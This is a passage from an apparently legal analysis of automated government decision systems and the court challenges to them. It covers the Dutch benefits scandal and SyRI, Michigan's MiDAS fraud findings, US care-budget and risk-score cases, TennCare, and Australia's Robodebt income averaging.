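*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, blamed all three branches of the state when it appeared in December 2020. It faulted legislators for a rigid act, the tax office for treating parents as a group rather than as individuals, and the administrative courts for helping to sustain a ruthless application of the law that went beyond what the law prescribed. The committee wrote that parents "never had a chance". Its remit excluded blacklists and the use of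 nationality in risk profiles, and the Venice Commission said it could not establish causes, so neither inquiry shows how much of the harm the risk model caused.

The Venice Commission judged the system as a whole less harshly. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), a summary for the press, says that "eventually the rule of law mechanisms did work", and points to the ombudsman, the inquiry and the amended law. By then, however, parents had lived with the debts for up to a decade. The commission recommended hardship clauses, simple complaint procedures, easier access to information, and a way for judges to tell legislators when a law was causing problems. A month later, in November 2021, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division published a review of its own case law, in which it concluded that it had kept to the strict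 line for too long and apologized to the parents.

### SyRI and the secret score

The Hague District Court was less willing to accept secrecy in a separate case about fraud-detection software. The software, SyRI (System Risk Indication), let public bodies combine their data on people's work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing, and applied a risk model to pick out people worth investigating. The government had used it in poorer neighborhoods. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state.

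On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and declared it had no binding force. The state had refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behavior to avoid detection. The court said it therefore could not verify what the system did. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so they could hardly defend themselves. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is legitimate and did not prohibit risk scoring. It left open whether a SyRI report fell under the European right to contest automated decisions. The state did not appeal.

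In this case the state lost because it had not produced enough evidence to justify the system, the reverse of what happened to the parents. But disclosure of this kind would have solved only part of the parents' problem, because a mother who fully understood the risk model would still have owed €9,600 over a missing €400.

### Redress on the parent's word

When the government began compensating parents in 2020, it aimed to avoid putting them through the same thing again. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied, and the redress agency had recognized 43,753 of them as victims (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000. The underlying formula awards 25 percent of the amount the parent lost, plus €500 for every half-year the problem lasted.

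The minimum is more than the formula would give the mother in the example. If the tax office had reclaimed €9,600 from her and the matter had lasted ten years, she would receive €2,400 plus €10,000. Adding back the original €9,600 would bring the total to €22,000, still less than the minimum. About 60 percent of recognized parents received exactly the minimum, and the average was about €40,400.

Parents did not have to prove much to qualify for compensation. One ground was bias, which included stopping a parent's benefit without looking at her individual case. If a parent said she had never received a written request for proof, and the agency had no copy of one, the agency believed her. This was reasonable because a parent cannot easily prove that a letter never arrived in 2009, and the state had already shown itself careless with its files.

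Quick assessments also made mistakes in the other direction. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministry answers to the lower house of parliament, 14,805 parents failed a brief first check but qualified after a full assessment. They made up about a third of everyone the agency recognized. The full assessment took more time and gave parents more room to tell their story, so many of them would have been rejected if the agency had judged strictly on files with little evidence.

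### The price of a light burden

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) summarizes the report, which drew on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. The tax office had kept a database of its letters. According to NRC's sources, officials warned from the start that many of the parents had received letters, but those in charge blocked use of the records because they feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again. Government auditors examined the database, and the ministry told parliament in February 2026 that it considered the records accurate and complete.

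Palmen rejects the figure. She told parliament that the database shows that a standard letter went out but does not reliably show what the parent did next. Some parents handed in papers at a tax office counter, where staff did not always register them correctly. A missing reply was never a separate ground for compensation, only one of several circumstances that could point to bias. But she conceded that replies to the mass mailing were unlikely to have been lost on a large scale, and that people inside the agency had questioned the policy before 2024. About 34,000 parents qualified for compensation at least partly because of bias. Nobody has reassessed their files, so the 20,000 is an informed estimate from insiders and could be well off, but a small true number would be surprising.

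If it is right, the minimum awards alone cost 20,000 × €30,000, or €600 million. That is about a third of the €1.7 billion the state had paid in basic compensation by the end of 2025, and 9 percent of the €6.9 billion total. The true cost is higher, because recognition can also lead to debt relief, further damages and payments for children. The ministry has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation. Even so, most of the bill did not come from accepting the word of parents the agency should have doubted.

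An agency can place a light burden of proof on parents and still check its own records. The agency could have accepted a parent's word unless a search turned up evidence against it, which is how a presumption normally works. Instead, it assumed that the letter records were incomplete, did not look into them properly until 2024, and treated an empty file as confirmation. Much of the €600 million is better attributed to this failure to search than to the light burden of proof.

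In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter of 3 July 2026, Palmen refused to reassess anyone and confirmed that parents can keep what they received. But the ministry does use the letter database against people who file objections or go to court, so parents risk facing this evidence only if they ask for more than they were awarded.

One family received more than €690,000 in compensation, and two of the children, now adults, sued for more than the €8,000 and €10,000 they had been given. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026) reports that the Midden-Nederland court accepted the ministry's letter records, which showed repeated requests for proof between 2007 and 2009, and concluded that the tax office had not treated their mother with bias. Their lawyer expects to appeal.

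The burden becomes heavier again for parents who want compensation for their actual losses, such as a house or a business. They can choose a route with fixed amounts. In the individual calculation that opened in 2026, however, the parent must make it plausible that the benefit problems caused the loss, and show how large it was. By December about 16,000 parents were waiting for a decision on actual losses, according to the Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). (Raad van State is the Council of State's Dutch name.)

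Suing over the delay achieves little. Across the redress operation, courts had set the agency 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it missed 14,083 of them. The Council of State has suspended penalty payments for late decisions on actual losses until June 2027, because it is certain that the payments do not speed up the agency. It admits that the suspension is hard to reconcile with effective legal protection.

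### Evidence still missing in 2026

Besides the letter database, the ministry had overlooked a "data vault" with tens of millions of documents about the scandal. In August 2026 the cabinet said it regretted not telling parliament sooner that the vault had been rediscovered, as Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026) reported. A lawyer acting for hundreds of parents and business owners filed a criminal complaint against officials for withholding or embezzling evidence, according to Dagblad010's *Gedupeerde ouders en ondernemers doen aangifte vanwege datakluis* (2026).

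*En maar blijven liegen*, an article on the opinion site Joop about documents obtained by the broadcaster RTL, makes officials' conduct look less innocent than the cabinet's version does. According to the article, officials had known about problems with the vault since mid-2025. That September they discussed whether to tell the inspectorate supervising the agency's record-keeping, and were advised to leave the problems out of their letter. The inspectorate learned of them in April 2026. Nobody outside the ministry can yet say whether the vault would change the outcome for any parent. In July Palmen also told parliament that staff were going through boxes of files from the tax-crime investigators to see whether the files could be destroyed, and that it was still unclear whether they were relevant to redress.

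Two rulings on 25 November 2026 required more of the state. In one, the Hague District Court held it liable to the children of a mother from whom the tax office had reclaimed large sums for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017. The office had recovered part of the money by deducting it from her other benefits. The state argued that it had wronged only the mother and the children had already received a payment under a special scheme. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* gives the court's reasoning. The rules on childcare benefit protect the parent who applies for it, so a wrong to her is not automatically a wrong to her children. But the state could foresee that eight years of recoveries would push this family into serious financial distress, and it had to take the children's interests into account. The court called the case exceptional.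 It does not yet know what damage the children suffered, and it urged both sides to settle.

The Council of State's ruling of the same day concerned the "intent or gross negligence" label. A woman had applied for the payment owed to parents who had wrongly been given this label. The benefits agency refused, saying it had found no sign of the label in its systems, and she objected that she had no means of checking. The judges had agency staff demonstrate at the hearing how they searched. According to the Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026), the agency need not hand over the entire collection file, but if the file shows that it refused a payment plan for a reason other than the label, it must produce those papers. If the file holds nothing about any payment plan, the agency must explain which systems it searched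 and how, and respond to whatever the parent has said about the existence of records, rather than simply answer that there was no label.

That seems a sensible place to put the burden, because officials had often applied the label without properly recording why. The agency has ten weeks to search again and make a new decision.

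## The United States from 2011: benefit cuts and fraud findings by software, and the first court rulings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, with private contractors in 2011 and started using it in October 2013. The program accused people of unemployment fraud by following a chart of yes-or-no rules, usually overnight. These accusations were much like the Dutch "intent or gross negligence" label. By August 2015 the agency had made almost 68,000 fraud findings, most of which it later reversed.

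### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Under Michigan law, fraud meant an overpayment caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation, so the agency had to show both that it had overpaid and that the claimant had deliberately misled it. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, by Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS handled both points.

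Claimants reported their work every two weeks, while employers reported wages by the quarter. The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then correctly claimed benefits would appear to have worked the whole quarter. Khadija Cole's file seems to show this averaging, with wages of $733.45 and an overpayment of $362 in each of 13 weeks in 2014.

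A mismatch triggered a questionnaire with two questions. The first asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. The second asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits and offered eight answers, from "I needed the money" to "Other". If she chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or reported for her, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud, even if she had answered no to the first question.

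MiDAS also recorded intentional fraud if the claimant did not reply. People who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to reply, and those who used the post had 14. The email told them only to check their online account and did not mention fraud. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so many recipients had long since stopped drawing benefits and had little reason to log in. When letters came back as undeliverable, the agency kept writing to the same addresses.

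The agency then issued two notices with the same title and form number but often different case numbers. In the first, it explained why it thought it had overpaid. In the second, it told the claimant that her actions "indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information", without saying which actions. The penalty was four times the overpayment if the overpayment was $500 or more or the person had a previous finding, and twice the overpayment otherwise. A person with no previous finding therefore owed $1,497 in all on an overpayment of $499 and $2,500 on one of $500, plus interest of 1 percent a month. Cole's penalty was $18,824 on an alleged overpayment of $4,706.

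A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, then requests to intercept her state and federal tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency garnished her wages. Appealing on time did not reliably prevent collection. Grant Bauserman protested promptly when the agency demanded $19,910 in December 2014, but it took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it accepted that he had been eligible and declared its findings "null and void".

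MiDAS could not determine whether anyone had meant to deceive the agency. It used a missed deadline or a multiple-choice answer in place of the intent that the law required. Lawfare's recommendations for contestable systems would forbid this. Under them, automated criteria should never replace those in the statute, and a person should be able to raise facts that the software does not consider. The substitution seems to have been at least partly deliberate. CSG Government Solutions, one of the contractors, had recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh.

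### How often the findings were wrong

The state reviewed its fraud findings in stages and published several error rates, each for a different group of cases.

| Review | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Further cases, to May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Final total, decided by the program | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
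| Final total, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

The famous 93 percent figure covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases that the state then said MiDAS had flagged (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016; Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, gives it as the error rate of the whole system. The final figures, from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are better to use. They cover 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed and give an overall reversal rate of about 70 percent.

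A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person owed nothing, because the state said that in most reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, whatever the person had done. The 85 percent therefore measures how often the agency had accused people of fraud without the evidence to support it. A reversal still mattered to claimants who had been overpaid, because someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake owed $1,000, while a finding of fraud raised that to $5,000.

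Errors from averaging wages accounted for 72 percent of reversals in the second batch, nearly 5,000 cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The U.S. Department of Labor had by then disallowed the use of averaged wages to show that someone had worked in a given week. The agency now had to reverse a fraud finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. The agency therefore again bore the burden of proof and the inconvenience of an uncooperative employer.

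Appeals had corrected few of the wrong findings. Only 4,955 cases had gone through the appeals process, while 62,784 had not. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings. Administrative law judges were then changing 41 percent of the agency's decisions, and at that rate appeals would have corrected about 4 percent.

Findings that involved an investigator were wrong 44 percent of the time, about half as often as those the program made alone, but that is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The investigators may have had different cases, so the difference does not show how much human review helped. Some of that review probably added nothing, since staff could decide a case by applying the same chart of rules as the program.

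It is also hard to tell which cases a human decided. The agency once estimated that the program might have decided only 14.8 percent of the findings by itself. In its final figures, the share was 64 percent of the cases nobody appealed, so the two figures almost certainly use different definitions. MiDAS recorded either an employee's name or the word "batch" beside each stage of a case. An employee typed in Hyon Pak's answers to a paper questionnaire from two years earlier, and the closing of his case about four hours later was marked "batch", but another employee swore that she had decided it herself.

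### What the Michigan lawsuits achieved

The first lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in federal court in April 2015 and sought to change the agency's practices. That August, the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases. The parties settled in February 2017. Under the terms described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), trained staff would review potential fraud, the agency would send notices by post as well as email, employers' wage records would have to show which week the wages were for, and the agency would not collect while an appeal against a fraud finding was pending. The agency also reviewed the old findings and began refunding more than $20.8 million.

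A refund did not compensate people for the harm they suffered while the agency had their money. Ng reports that 1,100 of the people wrongly accused filed for bankruptcy. Two groups of claimants therefore sued for damages, one in federal court and one in the state courts, and only the group in the state courts got money from the state.

In the federal case, Patti Jo Cahoo and four others sued the contractors and agency staff. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit allowed a due process claim to proceed because any reasonable official would have known that taking benefits in the way alleged was unlawful. But Judge Lawson later refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected. He saw "strong evidence" that MiDAS failed basic standards of due process, but it had failed people in different ways. Some never received a notice, others received one they could not understand,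 and others ignored theirs.

The individual cases were also less clear-cut than the system's faults. Someone had opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding. Cole and another plaintiff had signed judgments admitting fraud while they were bankrupt, though a bankrupt person may settle for reasons other than guilt. Michelle Davison had a stronger argument that she wasn't given proper notice. She had given the agency the address of the homeless shelter where she was living, but it never sent the questionnaire again.

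The federal case against the state's officials ended in 2023 with the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. US officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established. By then, the evidence showed that the agency had not cut off current benefits for any of the four remaining plaintiffs, and that it had sent each of them notices, with a right to appeal, months or years before it took anything. The court held that the last two supervisors were immune because *Goldberg*, which concerned the stopping of current payments, did not clearly govern the plaintiffs' situation. It did not decide whether the forms had violated due process. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

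Bauserman sued the agency itself under Michigan's constitution. The state argued that he and his fellow plaintiffs had missed a six-month deadline, counted from the fraud notices. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the harm occurred, and the deadline started, when the agency took the money, so Bauserman had sued in time. Cahoo lost on much the same reasoning, because if the harm occurs at the seizure, the notices sent before it count as advance warning.

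In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that people can claim damages from the state for violating its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The agency pointed to the ordinary appeals process as such a remedy, but the majority replied that the plaintiffs were complaining that their property had been seized without a fair procedure, not asking for another decision on their benefits. Justice Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature may create such claims, and that under the majority's test a remedy from the legislature would count as adequate only if the judges would have chosen it themselves.

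The ruling let the claim go forward without deciding whether the allegations were true. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in January 2023 and final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people shared the money, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said all of them would receive more than they had lost.

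The agency itself said, however, that computer errors had led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). The settlement covered only those from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. It excluded a person whose wages the agency first garnished in February 2015, even if she had never received a notice and did not know what the deduction was for.

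### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

Other states used software to decide how much care disabled people could have. In 2011 Idaho began cutting the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities who were on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. A formula calculated each person's budget from an assessment of their needs. When people asked why their budget had fallen, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

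They sued in January 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court made the state disclose the formula. It rested on poor data. The state had started with records of past spending and discarded about two-thirds of them as incomplete or plainly wrong. In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process. He also found the notices inadequate, and held that people who could not manage an appeal alone needed someone suitable to help them. The state agreed in a 2017 settlement to develop a new method.

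Disclosure of the formula and the data behind it made this ruling possible. Without it, a person with a developmental disability could perhaps have shown that her assessment contained a mistake. To show that the formula itself was unsound, her lawyers needed both the formula and the data, and an expert to examine them.

Arkansas lost on a narrower ground. Until 2016, nurses there used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on an assessment and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Some people who had received 56 hours a week lost more than 20 hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and six others sued in January 2017.

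In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm. State law required the department to announce a new rule and invite public comment before adopting it, but the department's announcement had not mentioned the change of method. A trial judge struck the rule down in May 2018.

This was a relatively quick way to win because the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the algorithm had miscalculated anyone's hours. However, a department can adopt much the same rule again after announcing it properly, and Arkansas introduced another assessment-based system in 2019. Public comment might still have caught a serious error that emerged during the litigation. The software did not handle cerebral palsy correctly, and most of the people affected had received too few hours.

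### Two secret scores

Houston's school district scored teachers by their students' test results, using software from a private company, SAS, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its method secret, the district did not check the results, and teachers could not recalculate their own scores. Each score depended on data about other teachers and their students, so correcting one might change many others. The district did not rerun the analysis when someone found a mistake.

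In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but held that their procedural due process claim could go to trial. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets. If the teachers won, the remedy would be to stop the district from making such decisions with a method nobody could check. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

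A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had reached a different result in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The police had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company would not reveal how it calculated them.

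The justices upheld the sentence but set conditions on future use of COMPAS. A judge may not rely on it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence. The report must warn that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

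The two rulings differ partly because the scores carried different weight. Houston could dismiss a teacher based on the score, and Idaho's formula set the budget directly, whereas Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The judge's claim is difficult to verify, and he had mentioned the high risk rating when he refused probation. A warning that a score is unreliable also doesn't give a defendant the means to show that his own score is wrong.

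Loomis could check more of what went into his score than the teachers could. The program used his criminal record and his answers to a questionnaire. He could correct mistakes in either, but he could not see how the program weighted them. *Loomis* is defensible if due process requires only that a person can correct the facts about himself, but not if he must also be able to test the inference drawn from them, since a correct record can still produce a meaningless score. Judge Winmill's ruling in Idaho supports the more demanding requirement, because the fault in that case was in the formula, not in anyone's answers.

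Neither court ordered a company to reveal its secrets. As a result, the Houston district had to stop using the scores, while the Wisconsin defendant was left unable to check how his score was calculated. Houston's approach seems fairer, since the public body chose the product and could have insisted on access when it signed the contract. Lawfare recommends that governments insist on such access and that contractors not be allowed to use trade secrecy to block a challenge.

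No higher court has reconciled these decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, and the Houston ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026), in *United States*, a chapter in a survey of national laws, still cite *Loomis* to show how hard it is to win a due process challenge to an algorithm. They also find no federal act that sets general rules for automated decisions by public bodies, so anyone challenging such a decision must usually rely on the Constitution, the law of the particular program or state law.

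### Tennessee's health insurance

*A.M.C. v. Smith* was the largest recent test of those laws. Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In March 2019 it introduced software to determine who was eligible, and thirty-five people later sued on behalf of everyone the program had removed since then.

After a five-day trial in the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, Judge Waverly Crenshaw found in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that programming errors and design defects had stopped TennCare from consistently considering every category under which a person might qualify, and that TennCare had ignored information it already had. Some of the neglected categories were for disabled people, and he found that neglecting them also violated the Americans with Disabilities Act.

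The notices made these errors difficult to find. They misleadingly stated that TennCare had considered every basis for eligibility, and cited a 95-page set of regulations. They left out the 90-day period in which a person could send missing documents and have her case reconsidered. To get a hearing, she had to raise a "valid factual dispute", an evidential burden that was hard to meet after reading that TennCare had considered everything. TennCare did not accept a claim that a letter had never arrived as grounds for a hearing or for excusing a missed deadline, whereas the Dutch redress agency took the opposite approach.

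Crenshaw held that the policy on factual disputes, the treatment of missing letters and the omissions from the notices all violated due process. He wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits the law gives them. The plaintiffs won at least partly on ten of fifteen issues. They lost on others, including whether TennCare gave disabled people enough in-person help, because they had the burden of proving faults across the whole system.

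The judgment did not itself restore anyone's insurance, and the plaintiffs had not asked for damages. Crenshaw required the parties to try mediation twice before he would consider an injunction, according to *Federal court*, an account by the National Center for Law and Economic Justice, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) records that both sides agreed in September 2024 that the ruling was neither final nor open to appeal.

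### How long each remedy took

| Result | Case | Time from lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Program stops deciding fraud on its own | *Zynda* | 4 months |
| Staff review and better notice, by agreement | *Zynda* | 22 months |
| Rule on care hours struck down | *Ledgerwood* | 16 months |
| No dismissals on scores teachers cannot verify | *Houston* | about 3½ years |
| Formula for care budgets ruled arbitrary | *K.W.* | just over 4 years |
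| Notices and hearings ruled inadequate, remedy undecided | *A.M.C.* | over 4 years |
| Final approval of damages | *Bauserman* | over 8 years |

The quickest result came without a court ruling, when Michigan turned off one function of MiDAS. The state could do this without admitting anything, and the Department of Labor and the state's auditors were soon criticizing the system too. Access to formulas and data took years because the plaintiffs first had to overcome claims of secrecy and then pay experts to examine what they received. Damages took longest because the Michigan courts had to decide when the harm occurred and whether the state could owe compensation. For people who were too poor to wait, an order to stop collecting from them would probably have been worth more than a payment eight years later.

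Michigan had promised in 2017 not to collect while a fraud appeal was pending. In a later class action over debts from the pandemic, the state's Court of Claims had to order the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to stop collecting from workers who might have filed a protest or appeal on claims made since March 2020. The agency announced a settlement, again without admitting liability, in *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024).

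## Australia from 2015: income averaging and the debts people had to disprove

Michigan's software divided a quarter's wages equally among 13 weeks. Australia's Department of Human Services similarly averaged wages over periods of up to a year. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it used these averages to claim 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The government later admitted that it had no legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone.

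### From the tax record to the debt collector

Centrelink, the part of the department that pays benefits, calculates them fortnight by fortnight. Recipients report what they earned in the past two weeks, and higher earnings can reduce the payment. Employers separately report each worker's pay to the tax office, but as a total for the financial year or the part of it that she worked.

The department had compared these records before Robodebt. Compliance officers reviewed the files with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment, and often asked both the recipient and the employer for details. Under Robodebt, officers stopped using their powers to get information from employers, and recipients had to contradict the tax office's figure themselves, according to a speech by the judge who then led the tribunal that heard benefit appeals (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to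 Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*).

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a Federal Court judgment, describes the new procedure. The software spread a person's wages evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, she received a letter asking her to confirm or update her income by a deadline. If she sent nothing, or her payslips and bank statements did not explain the difference, the software treated her reports as wrong and her earnings as the same every fortnight. She then received a second letter stating how much she owed and that she could ask for a review.

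The department also added a 10 percent "recovery fee". It deducted the debt from current benefits, took tax refunds, and used private debt collectors to pursue people who did not respond. Many recipients struggled to find payslips from years earlier, sometimes from employers they had left long ago.

Staff took part in some versions of the scheme. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which both sides accepted in a test case, sets out the instructions in force in early 2018. If the post office had delivered the first letter and 28 days passed without a reply, an officer applied the averaged figure. If that produced a debt of more than $50, the officer searched the department's records for an explanation and telephoned the person twice. If nobody answered, the officer treated the average as accurate enough to establish a debt. The officer could not rely on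 the income the person had originally reported unless somebody had verified it.

### $13,000 that nobody earned

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the remaining 13 fortnights of the year on benefit. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 and gives the whole year as her period of employment.

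| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| On benefit | No | Yes |
| Actual wages per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Wages assumed by averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The system therefore calculates $13,000 of undeclared income (13 × $1,000) that never existed. The debt is smaller because it covers only the benefit she would have lost by earning that much. Under an invented rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, she would appear to owe $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. The recovery fee would bring this to $6,435.

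If her employer had recorded that the job ended halfway through the year, averaging would have correctly given $2,000 a fortnight for the first half and nothing for the second. The method works for people with steady wages and accurate employment dates, but Murphy thought it should have been obvious that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

A second woman might be on benefit for the same 13 fortnights but earn her $26,000 during them and report none of it. The tax office would have the same total for her, so averaging would again show $13,000 of undeclared income, although she hid $26,000. The result is wrong for both women and does not show which of them was honest, because an annual total does not record the fortnights in which someone earned the money.

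### How Deanna Amato came to owe $1.48

Deanna Amato worked at a café during the 2011–12 financial year, began studying full time, and received a student benefit from April to June 2012. The café paid her $24,811 over the year. The department averaged that over 366 days to get $949.05 a fortnight, and used this figure in place of the amounts she had reported.

In February 2018 an officer rang her twice, about a day apart, and left messages. Less than an hour after the second call, an officer raised a debt of $2,924.28 and added a penalty of $291.10. The department had been writing to an address she had left in 2014, even after one letter came back marked "return to sender". She had stopped receiving benefits, so she had no duty to tell Centrelink she had moved. In January 2019 her accountant told her the government had taken her entire tax refund of $1,709.87.

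She rang the department. Staff checked the debt and found that it included a fortnight in which the department had not paid her anything. They corrected that mistake but kept the averaging, so she still owed $2,754.82 including the penalty, less what the department had already taken. She agreed to pay in instalments.

In June 2019 she sued, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service. A month later the department finally used its powers to demand records from the café and her bank. The café's information arrived within seven days and the bank's within fourteen. The records showed that Centrelink had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by more than $480 in others. The department waived the $1.48 and returned her money.

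Before it raised the debt, the department could have settled the question by sending the same two letters. Amato had no power to make a former employer search its payroll records, and for most of that time she did not know there was anything to disprove.

### Four separate legal flaws

Averaging could not establish a debt by itself. The law based a person's benefit on their actual income in each fortnight, so an annual average could help only if other evidence showed that they had earned at a steady rate. Kyrou describes averaging as lawful only as a last resort in very rare circumstances. Relying on averages alone was a legal defect regardless of how often they were wrong.

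The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. An overpayment is a debt to the government "if, and only if" the social security legislation makes it one, and a 1982 ruling had established that an official must determine that a debt exists before demanding it. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) argued from these rules that the department had no authority to make former recipients prove a second time that they had been entitled to their benefits. It added that Parliament had given officials ample powers to obtain the real figures. The government gave up the case before a judge ruled on this argument, so it has less legal authority behind it than the objection to averaging.

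Even if the department had accepted the burden of proof, it would still have had to meet the standard of proof by showing that an overpayment was more likely than not. An average could not show this, as the example of the two women illustrates. The person's own reports were the only evidence about the fortnights in question, and officers had instructions to set them aside. A person's failure to answer a letter added very little evidence, since people with nothing to hide may also fail to reply, for example because they have moved house.

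Officers imposed penalties without establishing that the person was at fault. The legislation allowed a penalty if a person had refused or failed to give information when legally required to, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information. Officers added 10 percent when someone had not responded, even if that person, like Amato, had received none of the letters. Michigan had likewise penalized people for silence, treating it as proof of fraud and imposing far larger penalties.

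### Why hundreds of successful appeals did not stop it

Someone who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which offered two tiers of merits review. First-tier hearings were private, the department did not attend, and the tribunal did not publish these decisions. Either side could then ask for a second-tier review, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

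Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022, first-tier members questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. People who got this far won the point about four times in five, but there was only about one such decision for every 800 people with an averaged debt. Murphy's lower figure of about 29 adverse decisions covers the period to 30 May 2017. By then the department had already had plenty of warning.

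Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of those decisions in March 2017. Before ruling, he required the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and in its written answer it skipped two of the questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt. The department's lawyers decided there were no grounds to challenge his ruling.

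The department carried on as before and did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, although Australian government bodies are supposed to act as "model litigants", which includes being candid about the law. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted in 2023 that she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

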